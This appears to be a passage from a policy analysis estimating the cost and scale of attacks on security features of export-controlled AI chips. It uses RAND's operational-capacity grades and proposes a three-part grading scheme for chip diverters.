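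But the supply of machines and trained operators is also a limit. If each chip takes a week, ten thousand chips would occupy 200 machines for a year of 50 working weeks, and each machine would need an operator. Even a state willing to pay might struggle to find enough of both, and a smuggling ring almost certainly couldn't. The claim therefore seems right for this kind of work, but at recent prices the shortage of machines and operators supports it better than the cost does.

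Simpler physical attacks are easier to repeat. In the earlier scoring example, the invented Shenzhen firm needs four days of a technician's time to copy each additional key. At that rate, RAND's OC3 limits of ten people and five months would allow an attacker to treat about 260 chips. The OC4 limits of a hundred people and one year would allow about 6,250. Treating ten thousand chips within a year would take 160 technicians, more than an OC4 operation has, though the technicians would only need to follow instructions. If each technician needed their own $150,000 tool, the tools alone would add $2,400 a chip.

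China already has businesses that do delicate work on banned chips in volume. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes a company that repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and has a test room with space for 256 servers. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* mentions a second company that repairs up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the chip's original price. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found independent shops that salvage silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify it by hand. These reports don't show that the shops could extract a key, but if someone gave them a procedure that required only soldering and careful testing, the first company could process ten thousand chips in 20 months at its maximum repair rate.

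Laboratory work can also lead to an attack that can be repeated without a laboratory. Engineers might cut open thirty chips, discover a mistake in the permanent start-up code, and write a program that exploits it. If this work cost the assumed $10 million, the cost per chip would be $1,000 for ten thousand chips and $100 for a hundred thousand. Ansari's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns physical work on each chip.

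RAND's warning about the low marginal cost of a state's attacks also applies to chips. RAND gives the hypothetical example of a way to take control of the Chrome browser that is estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. That figure would overstate the cost of each further use for a state that already has the attack. Under the chip formula, a hundred chips with no losses cost an average of $102,000 each, but a state that has already found the attack pays only $2,000 for each one. For ten thousand chips, the average falls to $3,000, so having already found the attack makes much less difference.

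An operation's grade on RAND's scale can depend on whether the state has already found the attack. Finding the attack and treating a hundred chips costs $10.2 million, which is just above the OC4 budget, so the operation falls in OC5 on money alone. If the state found the attack earlier for another purpose, treating the same chips costs only $200,000, an OC3 budget. RAND's rule of counting only spending on the specific operation is sensible for comparing operations, but here it would give a well-prepared state a low grade. The state's advantage may not last, because the next generation of chips could require a new attack.

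### A grade in three parts

Finding an attack and repeating it require different resources, so a single number can't describe both well. Smartcard certification guidance scores them separately, but it grades the attack and assumes that whoever repeats it already has the instructions. A grade for diverters also has to record whether they can get those instructions. The grading scheme below is an illustration, not an established standard.

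| Part of the grade | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Capacity to discover a break for this type of chip | OC1 to OC5, taking account of laboratory equipment and practice chips |
| Repeating | Number of chips the diverter can treat without losing too many | Under 10, 10 to 99, 100 to 999, or at least 1,000 a month |
| Access | Ability to get a break that somebody else found | None, published, for sale, or shared by a partner |

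The grade has to refer to a particular type of chip and attack, because a repair shop may be able to follow one procedure but not another. The grade can also change even if the diverter doesn't. If a researcher publishes a software attack, everyone's access to it and capacity to repeat it improve the same day.

A small reseller in Shenzhen with 60 chips, $10,000 to spend and one technician would be at OC2 for finding the attack. If somebody supplied the instructions and a tool, his technician could copy five keys a month, at four days a chip, and would need about a year for the whole stock. If finding the attack cost the assumed $10 million, developing it himself would add almost $169,000 to the cost of each chip. He couldn't raise the money, even if December's B300 prices made the attack profitable.

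The reseller might be able to buy an attack. If each of his 60 chips earned a $10,000 premium and cost $2,000 to treat, he could pay up to $480,000 for the attack, provided the seller let him pay from his sales. That is slightly less than RAND's hypothetical $500,000 for the browser attack, but several resellers could share the cost. He would be graded OC2 for finding the attack, under 10 a month for repeating it, and "for sale" for access to it. If the attack were a program instead of a laboratory procedure, his grade for repeating it would rise to 10 to 99 a month, because he could unlock all 60 chips at once.

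A state institute with a hundred specialists and $10 million would be at OC4 for finding. If all hundred stopped their research and copied keys at the same rate as the reseller's technician, they could treat about 500 chips in a month of 20 working days, as many as the repair company handles. That would put the institute at 100 to 999 for repeating. It would still need 20 months to treat ten thousand chips, and its most skilled people would spend that time on routine work. It would do better to hand the procedure to a repair company or look for a class break.

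The institute's access would probably be "shared by a partner", because other state agencies might give it attacks they had already found. The reseller could benefit in the same way if the institute decided to pass a method on to him. His grade for finding attacks would still be OC2, but he would no longer have to pay to find that one.
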